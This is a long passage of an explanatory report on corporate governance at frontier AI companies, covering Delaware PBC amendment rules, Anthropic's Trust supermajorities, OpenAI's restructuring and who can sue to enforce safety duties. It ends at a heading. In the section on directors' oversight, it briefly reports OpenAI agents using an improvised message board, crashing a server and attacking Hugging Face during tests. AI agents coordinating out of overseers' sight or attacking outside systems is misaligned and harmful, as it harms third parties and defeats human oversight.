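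Under section 242 of Delaware's corporation statute, the board must normally propose a charter amendment, and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. Stockholders cannot start the process, so whoever controls the board can block an amendment by not proposing it. If an amendment would harm the rights of a class of stock, that class also gets a separate vote. The Trust owns all of Anthropic's Class T stock, so by default it can veto a charter amendment that weakens that stock's rights.

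A company can get round this protection by merging into another whose charter lacks the protective clause, because Delaware does not automatically give each class of stock a separate vote on mergers. Holders of preferred stock in Warner Communications lost a case on this point in 1989. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court reached the opposite result because Avatex's charter protected the stock against changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". A safety clause without similar words could be removed through a merger.

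A company can also get around its charter by selling assets, because the charter does not bind the buyer of its models. Section 271 requires a stockholder vote only when a company sells all or substantially all of its assets, so a laboratory could license its best model to a less careful company without a vote.

| Way out | Who must agree by default | How drafters can make it harder |
|---|---|---|
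| Charter amendment | The board, a majority of the voting stock, and any class the change would harm | Demand a supermajority or an outside body's consent |
| Merger | The board and a majority of the voting stock | Extend the protection to changes made by merger |
| Sale of substantially all assets | The board and a majority of the voting stock | Cover the licence or transfer of any frontier model |
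| Giving up PBC status | The board and a majority of the voting stock | Write a higher threshold into the charter |
| Sunset clause, which ends a right on a set date or event | Nobody, once the date or event arrives | Choose an event that the restrained people cannot bring about |
| Transfer of a special share | The holder of the share | Forbid transfers, or cancel the share's powers if it changes hands |

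Until 2020, a Delaware PBC needed the votes of two-thirds of its stock to give up PBC status. It now needs only a majority of its stock and board approval, unless its charter requires more. At Anthropic, the founders' share supplies 50.1% of the general vote, so any four founders could provide the stockholder majority. They would still need approval from the board, where the Trust's directors could refuse.

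Elon Musk founded his AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. It had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. The change became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from state records. Nobody outside the company had a vote or a right to advance notice, and its main owner had no reason to object.

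### The arithmetic of supermajorities

A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority to approve a change. If the threshold is T, any bloc with more than 1 − T of the votes can block a change, because everyone else together holds less than T. Blocking therefore takes more than 25% of the votes at a 75% threshold and more than 15% at an 85% threshold. Exactly 15% is not enough in the second case, because the other voters hold the required 85%.

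How hard an approval threshold is to reach depends on which votes count. If a safety-minded group owns 20 million of a company's 100 million voting shares and changes need 85% approval, the group can block any change. If the company then sells 40 million new voting shares to others, the group's stake falls to 14.3% and it loses the power to block. If the new shares carry no votes, the group keeps its 20% of the vote.

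Turnout also matters because most such thresholds apply to all outstanding shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. If only 80% of the shares are voted, an 85% threshold can't be met even if every vote is in favor. A company with millions of small stockholders may be unable to meet a threshold that a dozen venture capital funds could have met quickly.

A high voting threshold for amendments does little for safety unless someone with enough votes to block a change wants to keep the rule. If every investor would gain from removing it, 85% is not much harder to reach than 51%.

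### Anthropic's failsafe before the listing

Anthropic's original design let stockholders change the Trust against the trustees' wishes. Morley and colleagues, who drafted it, describe three ways to make changes. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees, as "a kind of failsafe" for the stockholders' interests.

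Anthropic did not publish the size of that supermajority. In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, argued that the Trust might therefore be powerless, since the trustees might never dare to displease investors if investors could cancel the Trust at will. He then bought the company's charter from the state of Delaware and published the thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). Stockholders could use either of two methods.

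| Method | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All voting stock together, leaving out Class T | 75% | 85% |
| Three groups, each of which must agree | A majority of the founders' voting stock, of the Series A stock (the first major investors') and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |

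Either method also required 75% of the board to approve amendments to the relevant parts of the charter. On a board of five that meant four directors, so once the Trust had elected three, any two of those three could block an amendment.

The founders had more power over changes than the word "failsafe" suggests. The second method required approval by a vote of their own stock. Each of the seven founders has about 14% of that stock, so from November 2025 any two of them could block a change. For the first method, Financial Express' figures for the eve of the share sale are a rough guide. Each founder then had 3.6% or 3.7% of Class A, or about 26% for all seven. If their share of the votes was similar a year earlier, all the outside investors together would have had only about 74%, well short of the required 85%, and five founders could have blocked a change that everyone else wanted.

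Amazon and Google could not help reach the threshold either. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that the two companies held no voting shares and so would not be counted in a vote on the Trust (*How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, 2024).

Stein-Perlman later came to think the thresholds reasonable but remained concerned, with good reason, about the Trust Agreement, which was secret at the time. A charter amendment needs the board's approval, and the Trust would normally have a class vote on it, so stockholders acting alone could probably use their failsafe only through the agreement. They might, for example, amend it to replace the trustees, or to make the trustees convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. On Stein-Perlman's reading of the charter, the Class T share lasts until the Trust decides to convert it. So even if two of the Trust's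 directors blocked a charter amendment, stockholders could still take over the Trust or end its special share by amending the agreement.

### Why investors wanted a failsafe

The drafters' defence is that nobody had tried such a trust before, so stockholders who had put in billions of dollars needed some remedy in case the trustees went badly wrong. The required supermajority rose over time because Anthropic expected to learn from experience and to need firmer commitments as its technology became more powerful.

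In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) worry about what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people who can override investors, choose their own successors and lose nothing if they are wrong. Critics usually expect such guardians to do too little, but Fried and Reiter argue that they can also do too much and defeat their own purpose.

When Unilever bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever objected but could not remove them. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that seven US states pulled almost $1 billion of pension money out of Unilever, whose market value fell by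 $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

Fried and Reiter put OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in the same category, because Altman returned within days and the directors who had pushed for it left. They credit Anthropic with avoiding the danger by giving investors a "kill switch". Trustees who know that investors can remove them will back down before a conflict gets that far.

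The evidence is thin because Fried and Reiter found only three companies with guardians of this kind. Unilever's shares also suffered in early 2022 from its failed attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business, so the boycott does not explain the whole loss. Stein-Perlman feared that trustees would back down whenever investors got angry. The threat that stops trustees from wrecking the company also stops them from delaying a profitable model for good reason.

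The Ben & Jerry's case shows that guardians can be hard to remove and still be bypassed. Nobody could easily remove the directors, but Unilever still owned the business and got its way by transferring the sales rights. Similarly, an entrenched safety committee at an AI company would protect the public much less if management could still license the models without its approval.

### Who can overrule the Trust since the listing

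Gioino's June 2026 headline was out of date by October because the founders' share carries more votes than all public investors have combined. Lichtenberg quotes the company's warning that these investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes.

The power to overrule the Trust has moved to people inside the company. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The employees vote through Class E stock, which Anthropic limits to "certain limited matters", evidently including changes to the Trust.

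This seems better for safety than the old arrangement in one respect. Class E votes depend on charitable pledges, so Class E voters have given up much of their personal gain from a higher share price. A hedge fund that wants faster releases cannot buy the votes to cancel the Trust.

But the Trust exists partly to check Anthropic's managers, and several founders are senior managers. If the directors chosen by the trustees blocked a model that the founders wanted to release, the founders could ask their own staff to help remove the obstacle. Staff can unite behind their leaders. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, 700 of the company's 770 employees, about 91%, threatened to leave for Microsoft. That would have been enough votes to pass even an 85% threshold. Many of those employees owned stock that the crisis threatened. Anthropic's pledges weaken that motive, but its employees also have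 salaries, careers and loyalties to consider.

Outside buyers have fewer ways to change the arrangement. Anthropic has said the structure could hinder an unwanted merger or takeover offer, according to UA.News. Its older charter also required the company to give the Trust five days to intervene before a transfer of shares carrying half or more of the votes. The Trust could call a meeting and replace a director in that time, but would hardly have time to investigate a buyer. Stein-Perlman would have preferred the notice to apply to transfers of 2%.

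### When the founders' share ends

The founders' share has no end date, but it ends once Founder LLC, the company that holds it, has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Selling stock doesn't end it. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of a personal holding and keep an equal say over the controlling vote. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds, asks companies to end unequal voting rights within seven years of listing.

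As founders leave, fewer people control the share before it disappears. If four founders leave, the share survives, and two of the remaining three can direct 50.1% of the votes. Those three could in principle keep Founder LLC going for decades.

The employees' votes end when the founders' share does, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. If nobody else inherits the power to overrule the Trust, the trustees will be most secure once the people who designed it and chose its first members have gone. The founders' stock would not give them a blocking stake at that point. They held about 22% of Class A after the share sale, but have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them about 4.5%.

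Anthropic has prepared another defence for when the founders' share has gone. According to KSL, the board will then split into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. With seven directors, the groups would have two, two and three members. If ordinary stockholders elected the whole board, an investor who won every contest would need at least two annual meetings to fill four seats. This would protect the board from a hostile buyer whether the board was cautious or reckless.

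### If the Class T share goes

The Trust's share has no expiry date either, but Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the Trust loses it. KSL reports that even if the share passed to someone not committed to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". Anthropic says it plans this way to preserve flexibility if circumstances change.

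Only the balancing duty of an ordinary PBC would remain. The new holder could choose a majority of the directors. The purpose could also be amended, and Willison found that Anthropic has already reworded the 2021 version. That change was probably harmless, but it shows that a purpose clause is as easy to rewrite as any other unless the charter protects it.

Directors could still vote against giving up PBC status while they kept their seats, but a new holder who wanted the status gone would look for directors who agreed. The Class T share therefore gives the purpose stronger protection than the purpose alone would give the public after the share was gone.

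### OpenAI's attempt to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's nonprofit had no stockholders who could vote it out, so the main way to end its control was for its directors to agree. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end that control. A new PBC would run and control the business, and the nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC and use them to fund charitable work in areas such as health, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had expected, that investors wanted ordinary shares, and that the nonprofit would become one of the best-funded charities in history.

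Critics objected that money was a poor substitute for control, because owning shares would not let a grant-making charity stop a dangerous release. The Not For Private Gain group asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the change. In February 2025 Musk, who was already suing OpenAI, led a $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's board rejected the offer, but it made it harder to argue that control was worth much less than that.

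The nonprofit's directors could approve the plan, but their approval alone could not make it lawful. Charity law required the nonprofit to use its assets for its charitable purpose, and the two attorneys general could go to court if the directors gave up control for too little or for the wrong reasons. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general.

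Nonprofit control of OpenAI survived without a supermajority clause because two public officials, who had no stake in the company and did not need its investors' approval, could object. The October 2025 agreement then set the terms, including the mission-only rule and the safety veto.

The officials did not save the old cap on investors' profits, which gave the nonprofit everything above it. The restructuring removed the cap and gave the nonprofit 26% of the equity instead. Altman argued in May 2025 that a cap made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but less sense with many competitors.

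Whether this was a good trade for the nonprofit depends on how much OpenAI turns out to be worth. Let C be the total that investors and employees could have received under the caps, and V the total value to be shared. Under the old rules the nonprofit would have received V − C, or nothing if V were below C. With 26% it receives 0.26V, which is less than it would have received under the old rules only if V is more than about 1.35 times C.

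| Total value V, if C were $1 trillion (invented figures) | Nonprofit under the cap | Nonprofit with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $800 billion | Nothing | $208 billion |
| $1.2 trillion | $200 billion | $312 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit is better off in ordinary outcomes but far worse off if OpenAI creates the extreme wealth for which it designed the cap. The warrant that gives the Foundation extra shares after a very large rise in value would make up some of that loss, while new share issues would reduce its 26% stake. Investors gained from removing the cap, while the public lost its claim on extreme wealth and had no vote on the change.

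In February 2026, reports noted that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement on its tax form. A nonprofit can reword that statement each year when it files the form, and the binding purpose in OpenAI's certificate did not change. Jesse Fried, who co-wrote the Ben & Jerry's study, told Gioino that the removal was "not that consequential" because the Foundation must still attend to safety under its agreement with the attorneys general.

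### Consent, notice and a future OpenAI listing

Paragraph 7 of the California memorandum gives the Foundation consent rights over the PBC, which Fried and Reiter describe as vetoes over major transactions. These rights help stop a merger or asset sale from ending the arrangement. The power to appoint directors is not enough by itself, because by the time the Foundation replaced the directors after a bad merger, the PBC might no longer exist.

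The Foundation's consent protects the mission only if the people who give it are independent of the people who ask for it. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would often be consenting to a transaction they had already approved.

Paragraph 19 entitles California's Attorney General to 21 days' notice of major changes, which is weaker than requiring the Attorney General's consent. Three weeks is long enough for state lawyers to ask questions, threaten a lawsuit and perhaps ask a judge for an order, but too short to value a company or investigate a complicated deal. Notice is still much better than the silence around xAI's change, and events in 2025 suggest that OpenAI takes the Attorney General's objections seriously.

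Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, the company might ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. The two states could agree without a vote by anyone the agreement protects. Fried's prediction is plausible, since OpenAI has already argued once that its need for capital justified a looser structure. A later attorney general might also be less concerned about AI safety or more worried about losing a large employer.

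Listing would give outsiders more information. Anthropic's Trust Agreement became public because the company sold shares, and OpenAI would probably have to publish its main governance contracts if it listed, perhaps including the one setting out the safety committee's veto. A listed company also has to tell its stockholders about a charter amendment before they vote on it, so it could not quietly drop its PBC status.

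### How hard a change should be

The case for entrenchment is that the people a safety rule protects have no vote on removing it. Investors, founders and employees can all gain from a release whose risks fall on others, and when the rule becomes expensive, any of them may sincerely come to believe that it has outlived its purpose. Investors who knew about a fixed rule when they bought their shares also paid a price that reflected it.

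But the first version of a rule is often wrong. OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that it would seek to release its technology as open source when applicable. If they had made that clause unamendable, the nonprofit would now have a permanent reason to publish the code of models that can break into other companies' computers. A 0.5% risk ceiling could also prove mistaken if scientists later found that their method of estimating the risk was off by a factor of ten. Fried also warns that designers should imagine successors less agreeable than the people they know, which is a reason both to limit a guardian's power and to prevent a future chief executive from cancelling it.

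A drafter can reduce the conflict by making rules harder to loosen than to tighten. The board alone might be able to tighten a rule, while loosening it would need a supermajority and the consent of a body with no financial stake. Some changes are hard to classify. Replacing a ceiling on risk with a list of required tests could tighten or loosen a rule, so the outside body would also have to decide which changes count as loosening.

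Delay may be the most useful device. A charter could allow the company to loosen a safety rule only after two votes at least a year apart, with the proposal published before the first. In the earlier release example, managers wanted to avoid a three-month wait that would cost $600 million. They would gain nothing by trying to remove the rule, because that would take at least four times as long as obeying it. A mistaken rule could still be removed in little more than a year. For emergencies, the drafter could let the outside body waive the second vote.

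## Who can enforce the duty in court

A company can break a safety rule without amending it. Someone outside the boardroom then has to persuade a court to enforce the rule, and the law restricts who can sue.

### Stockholders who want more safety

Under Section 367 of the Delaware Code's rules on PBCs, plaintiffs can sue over the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Open Casebook notes that ordinary corporations have no such minimum, so one share is enough for a derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) applied the minimum only to derivative suits, but since 2020 it has covered every kind of suit over the duty.

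The minimum stake needed to sue is far higher at private companies. Musk's lawyers valued OpenAI's for-profit arm at $800 billion, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). At that value, a plaintiff would need $16 billion of stock, so only the Foundation, Microsoft and perhaps a few other large investors could sue. At Anthropic, which is listed, a charity or a group of employees could pool the required $2 million of stock. OpenAI's minimum would fall to the same figure if it listed.

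Plaintiffs must also have owned stock when the directors made the decision, and must normally ask the board to sue before doing so themselves, or show that most directors could not judge that request fairly. They must then overcome section 365(b), which protects informed directors with no conflict of interest. In the earlier release example, where a three-month delay costs $600 million, a stockholder who proved that the board had never considered the danger might get an order stopping the launch until it had done so. The board could then weigh the evidence and approve the same launch.

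Investors rarely have a reason to bring such a case. A fund with 5% of the company would bear $30 million of the cost of the delay it was asking for. A holder with $2 million of stock in a company worth $1 trillion would bear only about $1,200 of that cost, but would have to pay for the case, because lawyers in stockholder suits usually work for a share of the money they recover and a suit for a safer release recovers none.

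No court appears to have decided a suit to make a PBC's directors do more for the public benefit. The first decision on the duty came in MPower's case, where the plaintiffs wanted a better price for their shares.

### Directors who never looked

A stockholder has a different claim if the directors failed to watch for the danger. Lawyers name it after *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware case about a healthcare company that had paid doctors for referrals. Directors are liable if they set up no system for learning about serious problems, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Either way, the plaintiff has to prove bad faith, and the judge in *Caremark* said it was possibly the hardest claim in corporate law to win.

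*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a claim that directors failed to monitor safety can survive a motion to dismiss. In 2015, a listeria outbreak linked to the ice cream maker Blue Bell killed three people, and the company recalled all its products. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular time for discussing food safety, and managers did not pass on the warnings they received. The company argued that it followed food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed, reasoning that the board had to make its own effort to monitor food safety because it was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream. The case settled for $60 million. In 2021, a Delaware judge used the same reasoning to let a suit proceed against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. That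 case settled for $237.5 million.

Safety is surely as central to a frontier AI company as food safety is to an ice cream maker. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety committees, so a plaintiff would probably have to show that the directors ignored warnings. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows how hard that is. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May 2026. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed a server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, before the attack on Hugging Face. These look like warnings, but a plaintiff would need evidence that they reached the directors. If they did not, the plaintiff could argue that the reporting system existed only on paper. A 2023 case about McDonald's extended the oversight duty to officers,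 so officers who saw the warnings could also be defendants.

The largest obstacle is that Delaware judges have mostly limited oversight claims to cases where the company broke the law. Stockholders of the software company SolarWinds sued after hackers broke into its systems and, through them, into its customers' systems. A judge dismissed the suit in 2022, mainly because the directors had at most mismanaged a business risk. A company could describe releasing a risky model the same way. A plaintiff has a much stronger case if the model's behaviour, or the company's handling of it, violated a statute.

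An oversight claim has advantages over a claim about balancing. It rests on the ordinary duty of loyalty, so section 367's minimum stake probably does not apply, and the charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages. But damages cover the company's losses, not the public's, and these suits are nearly always filed after an accident.

### Attorneys general and the California memorandum

Attorneys general can enforce a charity's purpose without owning a stake in it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI's nonprofit describes the state's authority, which extends to charities from other states that hold assets or do business in California. Delaware's Attorney General has similar authority over the nonprofit because it is a Delaware corporation. Neither attorney general has that power over Anthropic, because it has no parent charity and its Trust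 is not charitable.

If OpenAI ignored the safety committee's veto, California could ask the San Francisco Superior Court, which hears disputes under paragraph 24 of the memorandum, to order compliance. A user or a rival could not enforce the memorandum, because its only parties are the Attorney General and the nonprofit. For the same reason, an order would most naturally direct the nonprofit to use its control over the PBC. The memorandum sets no fines, and under paragraph 27 it can end only if both parties consent in writing.

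Under paragraph 18, members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must also be available to meet the Attorney General's office twice a year, and senior managers of the PBC must be available every quarter. The nonprofit must reimburse the reasonable cost of experts the office hires to review a major change, such as a sale of control.

OpenAI faces greater legal risk if what it told the state was untrue. Under paragraph 22, California's promise not to object to the restructuring holds only if OpenAI left out no material facts and nothing later changed that would have required it to update its information. Paragraph 28 adds that the Attorney General relied solely on OpenAI's information and representations, and reserves all of the state's rights. If a material statement proved false, the state could challenge the restructuring in court as though it had never agreed. A judge would probably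 hesitate to undo the restructuring after investors had traded the new stock, and might instead order more equity for the nonprofit or stronger safeguards. Even so, a challenge just before a share offering would be very damaging to OpenAI.

The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported in May that a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI had asked the Attorney General to investigate on this ground. The coalition wanted a review of OpenAI's contract with Cerebras, the supplier in which several OpenAI leaders held stakes, and of whether OpenAI had withheld details from the state. OpenAI signed the contract after the memorandum, so the complaint is strong only if the deal was already under discussion during the state's review.

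Attorneys general can also sue under ordinary consumer law, which does not depend on a company's mission. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, Florida asked the judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued in October, seeking penalties and an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

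The weakness of public enforcement is that it depends on one official's judgement. An attorney general has many other charities and companies to watch, and outsiders generally cannot force the office to sue.

### Enforcers of a purpose trust

If a purpose trust's founding document names no enforcer, US statutes usually let a court appoint one. The enforcers of Anthropic's Trust are the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders. They could ask a court to order the trustees to follow the trust agreement, or perhaps to remove the trustees. Trustees who honestly chose one good director over another would not have broken the agreement, so the enforcers could not use a suit to get the directors they prefer.

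The Trust's power to appoint directors is easier to enforce than the duty those directors owe. If Anthropic refused to seat a director the trustees had properly elected, the Trust could use section 225 of Delaware's corporation statute, which lets a stockholder ask the Court of Chancery to decide who validly holds a board seat. Judges hear these cases quickly, and the question is much simpler than whether a board struck a reasonable balance.

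However, the trustees could probably not sue over the balancing duty, because their single Class T share is far less than 2% of the stock and has no obvious market value. They would have to work through the directors they elect, who could vote for the company to sue.

### Donors and rivals: Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk gave OpenAI's nonprofit about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. In August 2024 Musk, who by then owned the rival company xAI, sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court in California. He claimed he had given the money on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open source. He argued that his gifts therefore created a charitable trust, which OpenAI's leaders broke by building a for-profit business. He also accused them of enriching themselves unjustly, and accused Microsoft of helping.

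In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the traditional rule that only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust, concluding that a donor who sets up a trust can enforce its terms (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, reproduced on FindLaw). California's Supreme Court had let a charity's trustees sue in 1964, partly because leaving all enforcement to one public office was impractical. In 2005, another California court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, over an endowed chair in heart surgery that the university had allegedly filled with an unqualified person.

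OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up any claim by donating through intermediaries, mainly donor-advised funds, which legally own the money once a donor contributes it. The judge replied that accepting this argument would reduce enforcement of many charitable trusts. The order helps future donors, but it is one federal trial judge's reading of California law, and other courts can disagree.

Standing did not settle whether a trust existed. A gift for a specific purpose can create one, but a gift for a charity's general purposes does not. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that Musk's money came without conditions, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Earlier, when Musk sought an order blocking the restructuring, the judge had indicated that proof of a trust would tip the case in his favour, according to Fortune (2025).

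After a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives August 2021 as the cut-off for that claim and dates up to a year later for the others. Musk argued that the breach was complete only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment removed the cap on profits. OpenAI replied that the for-profit arm had existed since 2019, and evidence showed that Altman had sent Musk a draft term sheet for it in August 2018. The judge adopted the jury's advisory finding two days later, so the court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

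Musk sought much stronger remedies than a PBC stockholder could expect. OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. Musk also wanted the judge to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

Any appeal has to wait because Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still open, and there is normally no final judgment to appeal until the whole case ends. On 19 May, Musk asked for a separate judgment. By August the judge had not granted it and had appointed a mediator for the whole dispute, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) says that an advisory verdict has no formal weight with a higher court, which would review the judge's own ruling.

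The short time limit makes it hard for donors to challenge gradual changes. OpenAI moved from a nonprofit to a capped-profit company and then to a PBC over six years, and a donor who waits until the change is unmistakable may be too late to sue. California's Attorney General has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, which is another reason to think public enforcement matters more than enforcement by donors.

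Rivals can afford a case like this and are keen to bring one, but their motives are easy to attack. OpenAI argued that Musk's attempts to hire its staff for a competing business amounted to "unclean hands", a rule that can bar a plaintiff who has behaved badly in the same matter. The jury never had to consider that defense, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. A rival would also tend to seek whatever slows its competitor most, which may not make the competitor safer. Anthropic is not exposed to this kind of suit over its founding money, because that came from investors.

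### Members of the public

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco Superior Court. They are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint. The nonprofits want an immediate order that stops each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current one, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

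The nonprofits' claim relies on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices, and not on charters or missions. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including building artificial general intelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. The nonprofits argue that these practices create a public nuisance and endanger other people's computer systems. Much of their evidence comes from the companies, including Anthropic's statement to the securities regulator that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

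Private plaintiffs can sue under section 17200 only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the companies' models. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in 2023, in a case where a medical association had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy, so the nonprofits have a fair chance of meeting this requirement.

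Winning the order will be much harder. California judges can decline to decide a section 17200 case that would require them to regulate a complex industry, and a freeze on frontier AI is close to an extreme example. The nonprofits also have to connect their broad claim of danger to specific unlawful acts by each company. In the suit's favour, an order against all five companies would address part of their usual objection to stopping alone, because their main American rivals would have to stop too. No court had ruled and no defendant had responded when Bot Mutiny covered the suit a day after the filing.

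### Penalties for breaking a published framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some voluntary promises legally binding. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If it breaks the framework or makes materially false statements about following it, only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation.

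The state has to show what the company promised and what it did. It does not have to prove bad faith, a conflict of interest or a failure to balance. The immediate release in the example would violate a framework that barred any release with more than a 0.5% risk of serious harm, however carefully the board had considered it.

A $1 million fine is small, though, next to the $600 million that the company would earn by releasing early, and even a hundred such fines would cost only a sixth of that gain. The company also writes the framework and can revise it if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Not For Private Gain points out that the document OpenAI published for this purpose in May 2026 is narrower than its older Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could break some of its older commitments without breaking this law.

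SB 53 may have more effect through stockholder lawsuits than through fines. A judge who treats AI risk as an ordinary business risk would dismiss an oversight claim, but a company that breaks its published framework also violates SB 53. If the directors knew about the violation and did nothing, a stockholder would have the legal violation that the SolarWinds plaintiffs lacked.

### Investors who say safety cost them money

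Suppose instead that the board orders the delay and an investor sues over the lost $600 million. At a PBC, the investor must hold the same minimum stake as a stockholder who sues for more safety, and informed, disinterested directors have the same protection in both cases. At Google or Meta, the directors would rely on the business judgment rule.

The investor's best chance is to show that a director had a conflict of interest. For example, if a director who voted for the delay owned a large stake in a rival that gained from it, the PBC statute would not protect that director. The OpenAI investor could also challenge the mission-only rule, which no court has tested.

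The investor would find a lawyer more easily than a stockholder who wants more safety would, because $600 million in possible damages can attract a law firm.

Securities law can make a company liable to investors who lose money because of a broken safety promise. Buyers of newly registered shares can recover losses caused by a material misstatement in the prospectus, usually without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If Anthropic's prospectus misdescribed how it tests models, and the share price fell when the truth came out, those buyers could sue for their losses. PBC status would be no defence, and section 367 would not apply. Companies can protect themselves by disclosing risks at length, as Anthropic did, and judges often dismiss claims based on vague statements such as a commitment to safety. Precise safety promises are therefore more useful to investors in court, which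 gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

| Plaintiff | Claim | Main obstacle | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBC stockholders who want more safety | Directors did not balance the three interests | 2% of the shares, or $2 million if listed; informed, disinterested directors win | At most an order to decide again; damages are unlikely |
| Any stockholder | Directors failed to oversee a central risk | Proof of bad faith, and usually of a broken law | Damages paid to the company |
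| PBC stockholders who want more profit | Directors gave safety too much weight | The same as for stockholders who want more safety | Damages only if a director was conflicted |
| Buyers of newly listed shares | The prospectus misstated safety practices | The statement must be specific, and the price must have fallen | Damages paid to the buyers |
| Attorneys general | A charity abandoned its purpose or broke the California memorandum | The official must choose to sue; no charity at Anthropic | Orders to comply; a reopened restructuring |
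| Anthropic, or groups of its large stockholders | Trustees broke the trust agreement | Little reason to sue for more safety | Orders to the trustees, perhaps removal |
| Donors to a charity | Breach of charitable trust | Proof of specific conditions; three years to sue in California | Assets returned to the charity; removal of leaders |
| Nonprofits and members of the public | Unfair business practices in California | Lost money or property; judges' reluctance to regulate an industry | An order to stop the practice |
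| California's Attorney General under SB 53 | The company broke its published safety framework | The company writes the framework and can revise it | Up to $1 million per violation |

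## Pressure from investors, staff and suppliers

A board of directors can vote to change a company's course without the court order that stockholders, donors and attorneys general need. But the vote works only if other people cooperate. Researchers can resign, investors can refuse to fund the next model, and suppliers own many of the computers the company uses. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days.

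### The dismissal of Sam Altman

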